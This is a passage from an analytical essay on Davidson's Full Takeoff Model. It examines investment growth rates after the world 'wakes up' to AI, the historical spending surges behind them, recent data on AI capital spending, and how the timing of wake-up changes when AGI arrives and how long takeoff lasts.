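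In the slides, the largest run grows by about 1.3 OOMs a year while it crosses the gap, with 0.8 from algorithms, 0.2 from cheaper compute and 0.3 from spending. The first two contributions rise because AI speeds up research. Spending contributes less than it did in the previous decade, even though the world has woken up, because developers run into limits on their budgets and on the number of chips in the world. So in Davidson's forecast, investment after wake-up grows faster than the low rates he would otherwise expect at that date, but not necessarily faster than in the recent past.

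### The lag in hardware progress

Growth in hardware research rises from 4% to 17%, far more than growth in software research does, but the effect on training runs takes years to build up. FLOP per dollar depends on the industry's cumulative research spending, which changes slowly even when the annual budget grows faster.

Suppose that annual spending at wake-up is 1 unit. Cumulative research is then growing at about 5% a year, slightly faster than annual spending, because the total still reflects the faster growth of earlier decades. One year's spending is therefore 5% of the total, and the total is 1/0.05, or 20 units. After t years of growth at 17%, annual spending is e^(0.17t) units, and the industry has added (e^(0.17t) − 1)/0.17 units to the total. Dividing annual spending by the total gives:

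growth of cumulative research = e^(0.17t) ÷ [1/0.05 + (e^(0.17t) − 1)/0.17]

The next table shows the results, with the growth of FLOP per dollar calculated at 5.2 doublings for each doubling of research. In the last two columns, annual spending also doubles overnight at wake-up and then grows at 17%.

| Years after wake-up | Cumulative research | FLOP per dollar | Cumulative research, with a one-off doubling | FLOP per dollar, with a one-off doubling |
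|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 26% | 10.0% | 52% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 33% | 11.3% | 59% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 40% | 12.5% | 65% |
| 8 | 10.5% | 55% | 14.4% | 75% |
| 20 | 15.7% | 82% | 16.6% | 86% |

Without the doubling, cumulative research is growing faster than 10% a year after a little more than seven years, close to Davidson's figure of about eight. It would take nine years if the growth rate at wake-up were only 4%. The rate could easily be that low if wake-up came late, because Davidson expects the growth of cumulative research to keep slowing until then. Reaching the full 17%, which would double FLOP per dollar every nine months, would take decades.

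The lag removes most of the gain from faster research growth. Over the first four years after wake-up, FLOP per dollar rises 3.7-fold, compared with 2.8-fold if research had carried on as before. Over the first eight years, it rises about 25-fold, compared with about 8-fold without wake-up. If cumulative research had started growing at 17% a year immediately, the eight-year increase would have been about 1,200-fold. These figures assume that research stays as productive as it was, whereas in the FTM each doubling of research yields fewer doublings of FLOP per dollar as chips approach physical limits.

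Software research has almost no lag, because it was already growing at 20%. By the same formula, cumulative software research grows at about 22% three years after wake-up and 23% after five. The rise from 20% to 25% adds only about 0.05 OOMs of software efficiency over five years, less than the largest run grows in a month. The world's stock of chips also responds with a delay when annual production speeds up. The FTM includes this delay, which makes takeoff slightly slower.

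The length of the hardware lag depends on what counts as hardware research. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses about $80 billion for 2022, which covers the whole semiconductor industry. Research on chips designed for AI was only a few billion dollars and had probably been growing faster. If cumulative spending on it were already growing at, say, 15% a year, the switch to 17% would cause no noticeable lag, and spending would have more room to grow before reaching the ceiling. A wider definition covering all computing and electronics would start at about $400 billion, only about a doubling away from 1% of world output. Davidson thinks the narrow definition is more relevant in the short run, when designers can adapt existing chips to AI, and the wide one in the long run, when progress needs entirely new kinds of computing. The $80 billion figure may therefore underestimate hardware progress soon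 after wake-up and overestimate it later.

### A one-off jump in research spending

Davidson worries that the model is conservative because it lets annual hardware research spending grow faster but not jump. The budget is small compared with what AI could earn, and he finds it plausible that spending would quickly more than double before settling into slower growth. He reasons that a company about to spend $1 trillion on a training run would find it worth spending $500 billion on research to double FLOP per dollar, while the whole industry's research costs $70 billion.

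As the table shows, doubling annual spending immediately raises the growth of cumulative research to 10%, which would otherwise take more than seven years. After four years, FLOP per dollar has improved about tenfold instead of 3.7-fold. After eight years, it has improved about 180-fold instead of 25-fold, a difference of 0.85 OOMs. The largest run grows by 0.4 OOMs a year once the chip share stops rising, so this difference equals about two years of progress.

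However, the calculation assumes that twice the money buys twice the research. Davidson doubts that the field could use so much money productively at short notice. He defines the 17% as growth in inputs adjusted for quality, so doubling the budget by paying the same engineers more would not count as a doubling. Even if the industry found twice as many good engineers, they would get in each other's way and duplicate some work, and the FTM includes a penalty for this.

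AI can produce a similar jump. Automation multiplies the research that people do in a year, so it affects the formula in the same way as a sudden increase in annual spending. The largest run takes about two years to grow from the trigger to the 20% mark, and in Davidson's example AI may have automated 40% of research tasks by then. If people cover only the remaining 60%, each task gets 1.67 times as much work. If we ignore the tasks that only equipment can do and assume all this help arrives at once, the growth rate of cumulative research would rise from 6.3% to about 10.5%. Investment alone would take eight years to reach that rate.

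## The historical investment surges behind the growth rates

To estimate how fast investment would grow after wake-up, Davidson looked for industries and research fields that had grown under unusually strong demand. He used the chip industry in its good years, arms factories in the Second World War and American science in the 1950s and 1960s. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he calls the resulting instantaneous growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

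### Chip production

Davidson expects factories to be the limit on chip spending after wake-up, so the *Takeoff speeds report* uses four kinds of evidence to estimate how fast an industry can expand at maximum effort.

| Evidence | Growth per year | Range he took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | 5–20% |
| Revenue of TSMC | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 15–30% |
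| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time needed to build a chip factory | 14–35% | 10–25% |

Davidson found revenue for the whole industry least convincing, because ordinary demand limits it and demand after wake-up would be far higher. Demand holds back a single manufacturer such as TSMC less, because it can keep growing by taking customers from its rivals. Revenue can also rise because prices do, but TSMC's investment in plant was on course to grow 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, which suggested that its output was rising too. Its workforce had grown only 8% a year, and Davidson doubted that it could raise output by 30% a year for long without hiring faster. TSMC can also recruit experts from competitors, which the chip industry as a whole can't do.

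Munitions are the closest match to the situation he had in mind, since governments at war bought nearly everything their factories could produce. American munitions output grew by as much as 80% a year, though from a much smaller base relative to the economy. Much of the growth came from refitting existing factories, and nobody can refit a car plant to make advanced chips. The supply chain for chips is also more complicated, so he lowered the top of the range.

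A chip factory takes two to five years to build. The figures for factories are based on the assumption that the people who run each existing factory can help to build one more in that time and train its staff. The number of factories then doubles every two to five years, which is growth of 35% to 14% a year. Davidson thought this optimistic and lowered the range again.

His best guess is about 22%, the average of the midpoints of the last three ranges in the table (22.5%, 25% and 17.5%). Including the industry's own revenue, with a midpoint of 12.5%, would have given 19%. He would be surprised by a rate below 10%, which seemed very low for a world doing its best to make chips, or above 40%, because production would have to double in less than 21 months.

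He also considered the growth of the AI chip market, about 30% a year, but set it aside because he suspected that AI chips were mostly displacing other chips in existing factories. This source of growth would run out once AI chips made up the majority of production.

### The largest run's share of the chips

The rate for the chip share has the least evidence behind it. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses one measurement, the growth in compute used by the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, which was about 300,000-fold, or 210% a year. Davidson subtracted 30 percentage points for cheaper computing and another 30 for rising world spending on chips. That left 150% a year for the chip share, or a tenfold increase every 18 months.

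He then lowered the rate to 110% in his detailed discussion and 72% in his summary, because developers would have to spread training efficiently over far more chips than before and he did not know how long that engineering would take. He was also unsure how easily manufacturers could switch from ordinary processors to chips specialised for AI. His forecast for the period after wake-up is therefore half the rate he measured for a period when few investors were paying attention.

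### Research on chips

Davidson had more history to draw on for research spending. The table gives the inflation-adjusted growth rates from the *Takeoff speeds report* and the total increase each implies over its period.

| Research spending | Period | Growth per year | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence | 1950–62 | 15% | 6-fold |
| US civilian | 1950–66 | 17% | 15-fold |
| US space | 1954–66 | 36% | 75-fold |
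| All US federal | 1937–53 | 11% | 6-fold |
| ASML | 2016–21 | 17% | 2.3-fold |
| NVIDIA | 2016–21 | 19% | 2.6-fold |
| NVIDIA | 2005–21 | 14% | 9-fold |

He called the figure for all federal research "sketchy" and suspected that total research grew more slowly than the civilian part. He took a range of 10–30% from the government figures. He also included NVIDIA and ASML, a Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips, because demand for their products was growing fast. Their figures suggested about 20%. TSMC was growing fast too, but its research budget rose only 4–5% a year while it put far more money into factories.

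Two other comparisons give lower growth rates. Semiconductor research grew by about 10% a year at first, then by less than half that. Estimates for other fields, which Davidson took from the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, range from 2% to 10%. He expected growth in chip research to match or exceed the top of that range after wake-up.

Davidson also considered research on covid, where the number of papers rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. The field had started very small, and he doubted that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as the established experts, but the episode raised his estimate of how willing scientists are to change subject. He did not include this growth in any average. It looks more like the one-off jump in research spending that he worried about leaving out than like a steady annual rate.

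He settled on 17% a year, this time without a formula. He expected very high demand for better chips, and he thought the world had enough skilled people in finance, physics and materials science for the field to double every three or four years. Growth below 8% would surprise him because research fields often grow that fast without special effort. Growth above 35% would surprise him because even space research, which started small, hardly grew faster than that, and because the whole semiconductor field would have to double in two years.

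The report also describes the best guess of 17% as a doubling time of about 3.5 years, which corresponds to a rate of 20%. The summary gives about four years, which matches 17%. Over eight years, the annual budget would grow about fivefold at 20% and fourfold at 17%, a small difference compared with the plausible range of 8–35%.

### Research on algorithms

For software research, the *Takeoff speeds report* relies on Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation, which uses the number of people writing papers as a proxy for the number of researchers. After adjustments for salaries and inflation, research effort between 2012 and 2020 grew 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs (data about networks).

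Davidson thought these rates were probably too high. People who write papers may not be full-time researchers, and he was not convinced by the salary adjustment because it gives newcomers the average pay for scientists in their country, when most of them are probably young. He used the lowest figure, 20%, as the growth rate before wake-up. He chose 25% for the rate afterwards, reasoning that AI research was a smaller field than chip research and was already growing faster than 17%. A rate below 15% or above 40% would surprise him.

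The step from 20% to 25% is a judgement that recognition would add a little to a field already growing quickly. No historical surge stands behind it. Fortunately, the choice of 20% over 36% matters less than it seems to, because he also used it to work out how productive the research was. Algorithms for recognising images improved by about 52% a year. Davidson halved this for AGI, which gives 26%, and then divided by the growth in research. The post-wake-up forecast amounts to:

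growth of software efficiency ≈ 26% × (research growth after wake-up ÷ research growth before)

A later growth rate of 25% and a past rate of 20% give a forecast of about 32%, which he rounds to 31%. Rates of 45% and 36% give the same forecast. If he had measured past growth at 36% and left the later rate at 25%, the forecast would have fallen to 18%, and wake-up would have slowed research down. The ratio of the two rates therefore matters more than either rate, and Besiroglu's data don't show how a wake-up would change it.

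### Objections to the precedents

Spending can grow faster from a small base. Space research grew 75-fold in twelve years because the United States did hardly any of it in 1954. The semiconductor industry was already spending about $70 billion a year on research when Davidson made his estimate. At 17% a year, that would grow to about $540 billion after twelve years, more than a quarter of the roughly $2 trillion the world spent on all research. Defence research is a better comparison because it was already substantial in 1950. It grew sixfold in twelve years, and using it alone would lower the rate only from 17% to 15%.

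A related problem with the ASML and NVIDIA examples is that a company can double its research staff by hiring from other companies, while the field as a whole has to find new people. Davidson makes this point about TSMC's revenue, but it applies equally to the research budgets of individual firms. On the other hand, both firms grew at a time when the world was not putting everything it could into chips.

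The choice of years also affects the rates, because a period that ends near the top of a boom gives a faster rate than one that continues past it. Semiconductor revenue grew 6% a year over 2012–20 and 18% a year over the last two of those years, so it must have grown only about 2% a year over the first six. By the same arithmetic, TSMC's revenue grew about 10% a year before 2019 and NVIDIA's research budget grew about 12% a year before 2016. The post-war American figures stop in 1962 or 1966. According to ITIF (2025), a policy institute in Washington, federal research spending peaked at 2% of GDP in the 1960s and has since fallen to 0.6%.

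Davidson can reasonably answer that he chose fast periods because he was estimating how quickly spending grows once the world has decided to spend. But precedents chosen this way can only support a growth rate for a surge that is already happening. They are not evidence that AI able to do 6% of cognitive tasks would start a surge, or that the response would be as strong as in the cases on his list.

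American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s suggests that recognising a problem might not be enough to produce a surge in spending. The government had an obvious economic and strategic motive to fund the research, and it spent $118 billion over 35 years, in 2008 dollars (Congressional Research Service, 2009). But in its peak year, energy research took 0.5% of federal spending, compared with 1% for the Manhattan Project and 2.2% for the Apollo programme.

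The source of funding also matters. Governments paid for the munitions, the atomic bomb and the moon landings, none of which had to earn a return. According to The Conference Board's *Maintaining the US Lead in Science and Technology*, the US government funded 55% of American research on average between 1953 and 1990, but only about 18% in 2022. If companies pay for most AI research, a disappointing product can end the surge, as the end of a war ended the munitions boom. Private money may also arrive sooner, because investors don't need Congress to pass a law. The FTM's growth rates don't depend on where the money comes from.

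The historical surges were also temporary, lasting five fiscal years for the Manhattan Project, fourteen for Apollo, and twelve to sixteen for the post-war growth in defence, civilian and space research. In Davidson's best-guess simulation, AGI arrives roughly seven years after wake-up, so a surge as long as the post-war ones would last until then, but one as short as the Manhattan Project would end too early. If AGI takes much more compute than he guesses, the simulation relies on rapid growth continuing for longer than it did in any of his precedents.

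### Megaprojects and the ceilings

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are also benchmarks for how large a single effort can become. The Congressional Research Service found that each took 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year. Cotra's projection lets the largest training run cost up to 1% of US GDP, two and a half times that share. Davidson allows about 1% of world output. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so his ceiling is about 4% of US GDP, or ten times the peak share of either project.

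He defends the higher limit in the *Takeoff speeds report* by pointing out that AI would already be adding tens of trillions of dollars to the economy by then. The distinction is fair, since Apollo was a cost to taxpayers, while a very large training run might produce something its owner could sell. But the higher limit then depends on that revenue arriving, and the megaprojects can't show whether it would.

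At its peak, Apollo took 0.4% of US GDP, which is about $130 billion in 2026. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data to estimate that the most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. For example, a budget that started at $300 million and grew at Davidson's post-wake-up rate would take about six and a half years to reach Apollo's peak share.

Total investment in AI long ago passed the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that capital spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or nearly 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. This spending is spread across many projects and purposes, and much of it pays for serving customers. But it shows that an economy can put a larger share of its output into a new technology than the Manhattan Project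 took.

### The budget of the largest run since 2023

After wake-up in the FTM, the budget of the largest run grows at 94% a year (22% plus 72%), which multiplies it by about 2.6 annually. Before wake-up, the budget multiplies by about 2.1 a year until 2030 and about 1.2 a year from then on.

Estimates of how fast the cost of the most expensive training runs has actually grown fall on both sides of a factor of 2.6 a year. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found a factor of 2.8. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 3.5, while a 2025 rerun of the FTM assumed an existing trend of about 2.5. Poleg found a much slower rise, roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or a factor of 2 a year.

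The estimates partly measure different things. Poleg follows the single most expensive run to date, so his series rises in steps and depends heavily on the models at either end. Developers disclose little about their largest systems, and Epoch AI warns that data on the compute used to train them has been limited since early 2025. The cost of the largest run is easier to compare than its growth rate. The 400-fold rise that Davidson expected between 2022 and 2030 would put that cost at about $200 million in 2026, within a small factor of Poleg's hundreds of millions. Davidson's forecast of this cost for the years before wake-up has therefore held up well.

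Developers' total spending on compute has grown much faster. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it rises about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These bills also cover experiments and running models for customers. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, shows different ratios of research compute to final training runs. A lab's compute bill is therefore a poor guide to the budget of its largest run. If the bills have risen about ninetyfold while the costliest run has become only tenfold more expensive, the final run must account for a shrinking share of the spending.

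### World spending on chips since 2023

The gap between the model and the data is wider for the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* uses company filings to track capital spending, which covers data centres and other long-lived assets, at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. This spending grew 70% a year after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Other counts are similar. Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated* reports figures from the market researcher Dell'Oro. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) adds up the plans of four of the five companies as of February, which came to about $650 billion for 2026, up about 80% from $359 billion in 2025.

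A 70% rise over a calendar year corresponds to an instantaneous growth rate of 53%. Davidson's post-wake-up rate for world chip spending is 22%, and he said he would be surprised by anything above 40%.

Capital spending includes buildings and power equipment, and much of it is unrelated to new chip factories, so it needs checking against a measure of the chips themselves. According to the Epoch AI dashboard, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after rising roughly sixfold in 2023. Performance per dollar improved by 49% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 implies that chip spending grew about 68% a year, almost exactly the figure from the company accounts.

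The next table compares growth in the model with observed growth. Each entry is the factor by which a quantity multiplies in a year. The observed factor for the chip share is a simplified calculation, growth in the cost of the largest run divided by growth in capital spending.

| Quantity | FTM before wake-up | FTM just after wake-up | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of the largest run | 2.1 until 2030, then 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.0–3.5 |
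| World spending on chips | 1.2 | 1.2 | about 1.7 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | about 1.5 |
| Computing power of new chips | 1.6 | 1.6 | about 2.5 |
| Chip share | 1.7 until 2030, then 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.2–2.1 |

The observed figures cover different years and don't all measure exactly what the FTM does. The company accounts include price rises, which the model leaves out, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Price rises weaken the comparison for spending but matter much less for computing power, which is measured by what the chips can do.

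Davidson's doubts about the AI chip market explain much of the rest. The 22% is an estimate of how fast the world can build chip factories, and AI companies have grown faster by taking a larger share of the output of existing ones. Data centres can also be built faster than many chip factories, with the largest taking about two years, according to the Epoch AI dashboard. The growth since 2023 is therefore compatible with 22% as a long-run limit on chip production. But the FTM starts from spending on discrete GPUs, which Davidson expected to rise fivefold between 2022 and 2030. NVIDIA's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 and then by about 70% a year, or nearly twelvefold in three years. Applying the factory rate to this narrower market left out the period in which AI chips take factory capacity from other chips.

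NVIDIA's sales also differed from the FTM's investment in that they jumped before settling into steadier growth. Wake-up in the model changes the growth rate of investment but never makes investment jump. Davidson had considered a jump only for research on chips.

### Recalibrating the two rates

Wake-up has an effect only because the growth rates before and after it differ. For the largest run's budget, Davidson's post-wake-up growth factor of 2.6 a year is within the range already observed. If the recent trend replaced his slower pre-wake-up rates and nothing else changed, wake-up would hardly affect the budget. If the budget were already growing 3.5-fold a year, wake-up would slow its growth.

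One repair is to raise the growth rate after wake-up as well. That would need evidence that developers can expand budgets faster than they have in recent years, and from a much higher starting point. The wartime and post-war surges don't provide that evidence. The fastest of them, American munitions output, grew by up to 80% a year compounded continuously, or about 2.2-fold, and it started from a small share of the economy. The alternative is to accept that wake-up has little effect on training spending. Its remaining effect would come from the assumed pause in the chip share after 2030.

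The same data make the limits on growth more important. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. To keep up fourfold growth, the world would then have to more than double its AI capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

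Money may run short sooner. Epoch AI found that cash from operations at the five technology companies grew by about 23% a year while their capital spending grew by about 70%. On those trends, spending would catch up with cash around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their investment. They are still profitable, and Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of Anthropic suggested that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In the FTM, chip spending grows at 22% until it reaches 10% of world output, regardless of how it is financed. Spending of $1 trillion a year would take about ten years to reach that limit at 22%, but a little over four at the recent 53%, so a modeller who adopts the faster rate also has to decide whether 10% is a believable limit.

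None of these figures directly measures research spending, which Davidson assumed would grow by 17% for chips and 25% for algorithms. Capital spending pays for data centres, and a company can double it without hiring another chip designer. For hardware research, the rise from 4% to 17% is still based on the post-war budgets and the accounts of two companies up to 2021.

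## How the trigger's timing affects the arrival date and takeoff duration

In the Full Takeoff Model, once the largest training run reaches its ceiling of about 10% of the world's computing power, its effective compute depends on how many chips the world has, how good they are and how efficient algorithms have become. The year developers started to concentrate chips no longer matters. A late wake-up therefore delays AGI only if it leaves the world with fewer chips, worse chips or worse algorithms, or if AGI arrives before the run reaches its ceiling. The takeoff duration is more sensitive to the wake-up's timing, because the run's share of computing power can rise either before or after AI can automate 20% of tasks.

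### A simplified model

This can be worked out with a simplified calculation that leaves out AI's help with research. Measure effective compute in OOMs and start the clock when AI could automate 1% of tasks, with AGI a further D OOMs away. The largest run grows at g₀ OOMs a year until wake-up at time t, and at g₁ afterwards. Wake-up also starts a surge in the chip share, worth S OOMs in total. If the surge finishes before AGI arrives at time T, the growth before wake-up, the surge and the growth after wake-up must add up to the whole distance:

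D = g₀t + S + g₁(T − t)

Solving for T gives:

T = (D − S)/g₁ + t(1 − g₀/g₁)

The first term is the arrival date if the world wakes up at the 1% mark. The second is how much a later wake-up delays arrival, which is 1 − g₀/g₁ years for each year after that mark. If the run grows equally fast before and after wake-up, apart from the surge, the second term is zero.

With Davidson's best guesses, AGI is about 6 OOMs above the 1% mark and 4 OOMs above the 20% mark. Suppose the surge adds 1 OOM and both growth rates are 0.4 OOMs a year, the rate he expects once the chip share stops rising. Then T is (6 − 1)/0.4 = 12.5 years, whether the world wakes up at 1% or at 20%.

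The trigger's timing does change the takeoff duration. If the world wakes up at 1% and the chip share rises quickly, the surge ends before AI reaches the 20% mark, and the remaining 4 OOMs take 10 years. If the world wakes up at 20%, five years later, the surge covers 1 of those 4 OOMs and takeoff lasts 7.5 years. The surge saves 2.5 years in both cases, but an early surge saves them before the 20% mark, where the measurement of takeoff starts.

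With the early wake-up, takeoff lasts 9.6 years rather than ten because the last part of the surge falls inside it. At Davidson's speed of 0.7 OOMs a year during the surge, the run reaches the 20% mark in 2.9 years, while the chip share takes 3.3 years to rise by 1 OOM. With the 6% trigger, more of the surge falls inside takeoff, which then lasts 9 years.

Davidson estimates that takeoff would last about 8 years without AI's help, counting the whole surge as part of takeoff. The *Takeoff speeds report* also assumes that wake-up has happened by the time AI reaches the 20% mark, which Davidson considers very likely. Both assumptions can hold together only if the world wakes up exactly at 20%. With a 6% trigger, the chip share has used up more than half of its room to grow by the 20% mark, so in the simplified model his estimate is about a year and a half too short.

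### If AGI arrives during the surge

The zero penalty depends on the surge finishing in time. If AGI arrives while the chip share is still rising, the run grows at the surge speed, gₛ, all the way from wake-up to AGI. The size of the surge drops out of the equation:

T = D/gₛ + t(1 − g₀/gₛ)

With speeds of 0.4 before wake-up and 0.7 after it, each year's delay in wake-up postpones AGI by 0.43 years, or about five months. This happens because the chip share still has room to grow when AGI arrives, and an earlier wake-up would have used more of that room.

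At these speeds, a 1-OOM surge lasts 3.3 years, during which the training run grows by 2.3 OOMs. AGI therefore arrives mid-surge only if it is less than 2.3 OOMs away at wake-up. On the FTM's best-guess scale, AI could automate about 50% of tasks when it is 2.3 OOMs short of AGI. With a trigger at 3%, 6% or even 40% of tasks, the surge would finish before AGI arrives.

Both formulas are versions of the same rule. Delaying wake-up by a year delays AGI by 1 − (speed before wake-up ÷ speed when AGI arrives) years. Everything after wake-up shifts a year later, but the run also gains an extra year of growth at the old speed. The faster the run is growing when AGI arrives, the less time that extra growth saves.

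### Faster growth after wake-up

Davidson expects the training run to grow at different speeds before and after wake-up, even when the chip share is constant. His best guesses imply growth of about 0.31 OOMs a year before wake-up (after 2030, when he holds the chip share constant) and about 0.39 OOMs a year three years after it. If growth after wake-up stayed at 0.39, each year's delay in wake-up would push the arrival date back by about 0.2 years.

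The lag in hardware research increases the delay to AGI, because a late wake-up also postpones the years in which hardware improves fastest. Without the surge, and with Davidson's rates for chips, hardware and software, the run grows by about 0.40 OOMs a year at four years after wake-up, 0.47 at eight and 0.52 at twelve. By the rule above, waking up a year later delays AGI by about 0.24 years if AGI arrives four years after wake-up, 0.34 if it arrives after eight and 0.41 if it arrives after twelve.

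The lag also changes the takeoff duration. With an earlier wake-up, part of the lag passes before takeoff begins, which shortens takeoff. But an earlier wake-up also moves the surge to before the 20% mark, which lengthens takeoff. With Davidson's rates, the surge has the larger effect. Takeoff lasts 8.6 years if the world wakes up at 1% and 7.5 years if it wakes up at 20%. This 1.1-year difference is about half the difference with equal speeds.

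For trigger levels that fit Davidson's other estimates, a later trigger delays AGI only modestly. With his rates and no help from AI, raising the trigger from 6% to 12% delays wake-up by about two years and AGI by about nine months. Lowering it to 3% brings AGI forward by about five months. By comparison, AGI arrives about two years later if it takes 1 OOM more compute than expected and the trigger stays at the same level of compute. Davidson's estimate of the compute AGI requires is uncertain by many OOMs.

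### Help from AI

Once AI helps with research, the date of the surge matters even if the run grows equally fast before and after wake-up. The surge in effect skips 1 OOM of ordinary progress, which saves the time that OOM would have taken. Early in the simulation, people do nearly all the research and each OOM takes years. Later, AI does much of the work and an OOM takes months, so a late surge saves less time.

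We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that AI able to automate a share x of tasks multiplies the speed of everything except the chip share by 1/(1 − x), the minimum gain in Davidson's simplified model. Without a surge, AI's help then cuts the time to cross the gap from 10 years to 4.2, close to the reduction in his full simulation from about 12 years to about 5. The table adds a 1-OOM surge and compares three versions of the calculation. Each cell gives the years from the 1% mark to AGI, then the takeoff duration after the slash.

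| Version | Trigger at 1% | Trigger at 6% | Trigger at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speeds, no help from AI | 12.5 / 9.6 | 12.5 / 9.0 | 12.5 / 7.5 |
| Davidson's rates, no help from AI | 11.6 / 8.6 | 12.4 / 8.3 | 14.0 / 7.5 |
| Equal speeds, with help from AI | 6.5 / 3.9 | 6.8 / 3.4 | 7.5 / 3.0 |

When AI speeds up progress, moving the trigger from 1% to 20% delays AGI by about a year, even though the underlying growth rates are equal. This is partly because progress is so fast that AGI can arrive before the surge ends. If the world wakes up at 20%, AGI arrives three years after that, when the chip share is still just below its ceiling.

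The calculation leaves out another disadvantage of waking up late, which is that the world assigns large amounts of computing power to AI software researchers only after wake-up. Suppose AI has automated 40% of research tasks by the time it can automate 20% of the economy's. If it only matches what people used to produce on those tasks, research output rises 1.7-fold. With unlimited copies, the limit in his simplified model is about 4.6-fold. A world that has not woken up by then stays nearer the lower figure. At 6% automation the range is only 1.06-fold to 1.2-fold, so waking up at 6% instead of 1% reduces research output very little.

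### When the arrival date is most sensitive

The trigger matters more when AGI takes little compute to train. Davidson argues that takeoff is then faster because the gap between 20% and AGI has to be smaller, and because the chip share is still low when AI starts to cross that gap, which leaves more room for a surge.

The *Takeoff speeds report* lowers its best guess for the gap to 2–3 OOMs if AGI requires only 10³⁰ FLOP. With a gap of 2.5 OOMs, the program puts the 6% trigger at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 3.3 OOMs below AGI. The report estimates that the chip share would have room to grow by 1–3 OOMs if AI reaches 20% before 2030. With 2 OOMs of room, the run could grow by 4.7 OOMs during the surge, so AGI would arrive before the surge ended.

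The trigger then has the opposite effect from the one in the original example. Its timing changes the arrival date but not the length of takeoff, which is about 3.6 years (2.5/0.7) whether the world wakes up at 6% or at 20%, because the surge is running throughout. How much a later trigger delays arrival depends on what developers would have done without wake-up. If the chip share had stayed constant, waking up a year later would delay arrival by 0.56 years. But AI this easy to build would probably reach the trigger before 2030, a period when Davidson already expects the chip share to grow by 55% a year. The training run would then grow by 0.55 OOMs a year before wake-up, and waking up a year later would delay arrival by only 0.21 years.

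How much a later wake-up delays arrival also depends on the speed of the surge, and Davidson considers a very wide range of speeds. At the fastest, the chip share grows a hundredfold in a year. The training run would then grow by about 2.3 orders of magnitude a year, and a wake-up one year later would delay arrival by more than nine months, even if the chip share had already been growing at 55% a year.

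A large rise in the other growth rates has a similar effect. At the top of Davidson's ranges for growth in chip spending, hardware research and software research, delaying wake-up by a year delays AGI by about 0.65 years if the surge finishes before AGI arrives. With his best-guess rates, the delay to AGI rises from roughly 0.35 years to 0.45 if spending on hardware research also doubles overnight, as he suggests it might. At the bottom of all three ranges, the largest run would grow slightly more slowly after wake-up than his best guesses imply it grows beforehand, so a late wake-up would bring AGI forward. A late wake-up would also bring AGI forward if the largest run kept growing at its earlier rate of about 1 OOM a year until wake-up, because Davidson's surge is slower than that.

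Raising the ceiling on the chip share lengthens the surge. If one run could use all the world's chips instead of a tenth, the surge would be 2 OOMs instead of 1. In the equal-speeds example, AGI would arrive 2.5 years sooner if the surge had time to finish. That would require wake-up to happen before AI could automate about 12% of tasks, compared with 50% for a 1-OOM surge. With 2.3 OOMs of room, the surge would not finish in time even with the 6% trigger.

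Davidson links low training requirements with fast growth in investment in his Monte Carlo analysis, because spending that starts from a lower base is easier to increase. Runs in which AGI is easy to build therefore tend to have both the fastest surges in investment and the most room for them.

The surge may also save more time than its size in FLOP implies. Davidson treats better algorithms as a fixed multiplier on compute, but the reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that they help more at larger scales. The reviewer cites Droppo and Elibol's measurements of how errors fall with training compute in transformers and in LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. Moving to transformers was equivalent to raising compute to the power 1.18, so 1 OOM of extra compute counted as 1.18 OOMs. After three such advances, 1 OOM would count as about 1.6, and the surge would save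 about four years instead of 2.5. The date of the surge would still make no difference in the equal-speeds example, because only the compute and algorithms available at the end determine when AGI arrives.

### Spending early to slow takeoff

Davidson suggests scaling up training runs early to make takeoff less abrupt. In the simplified model, if the larger runs use up the room for growth in the chip share and change nothing else, takeoff lengthens from 7.5 years to more than 9 and the AGI arrival date does not change. People would have longer to study systems nearly as capable as AGI, which Davidson expects to be particularly useful for making AI safe.

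The result is different if the larger runs also wake up investors. In the version with Davidson's rates, waking up at 1% instead of 20% lengthens takeoff by 1.1 years and brings AGI forward by 2.4 years. The time between the 1% and 20% marks falls from 6.5 years to 3, and Davidson mentions this loss of time for safety research and other preparations as an argument against scaling up early. Whether it is worth losing 3.5 years before the 20% mark to gain 1.1 years after it depends on how much more valuable a year of this work is once AI can automate 20% of tasks.

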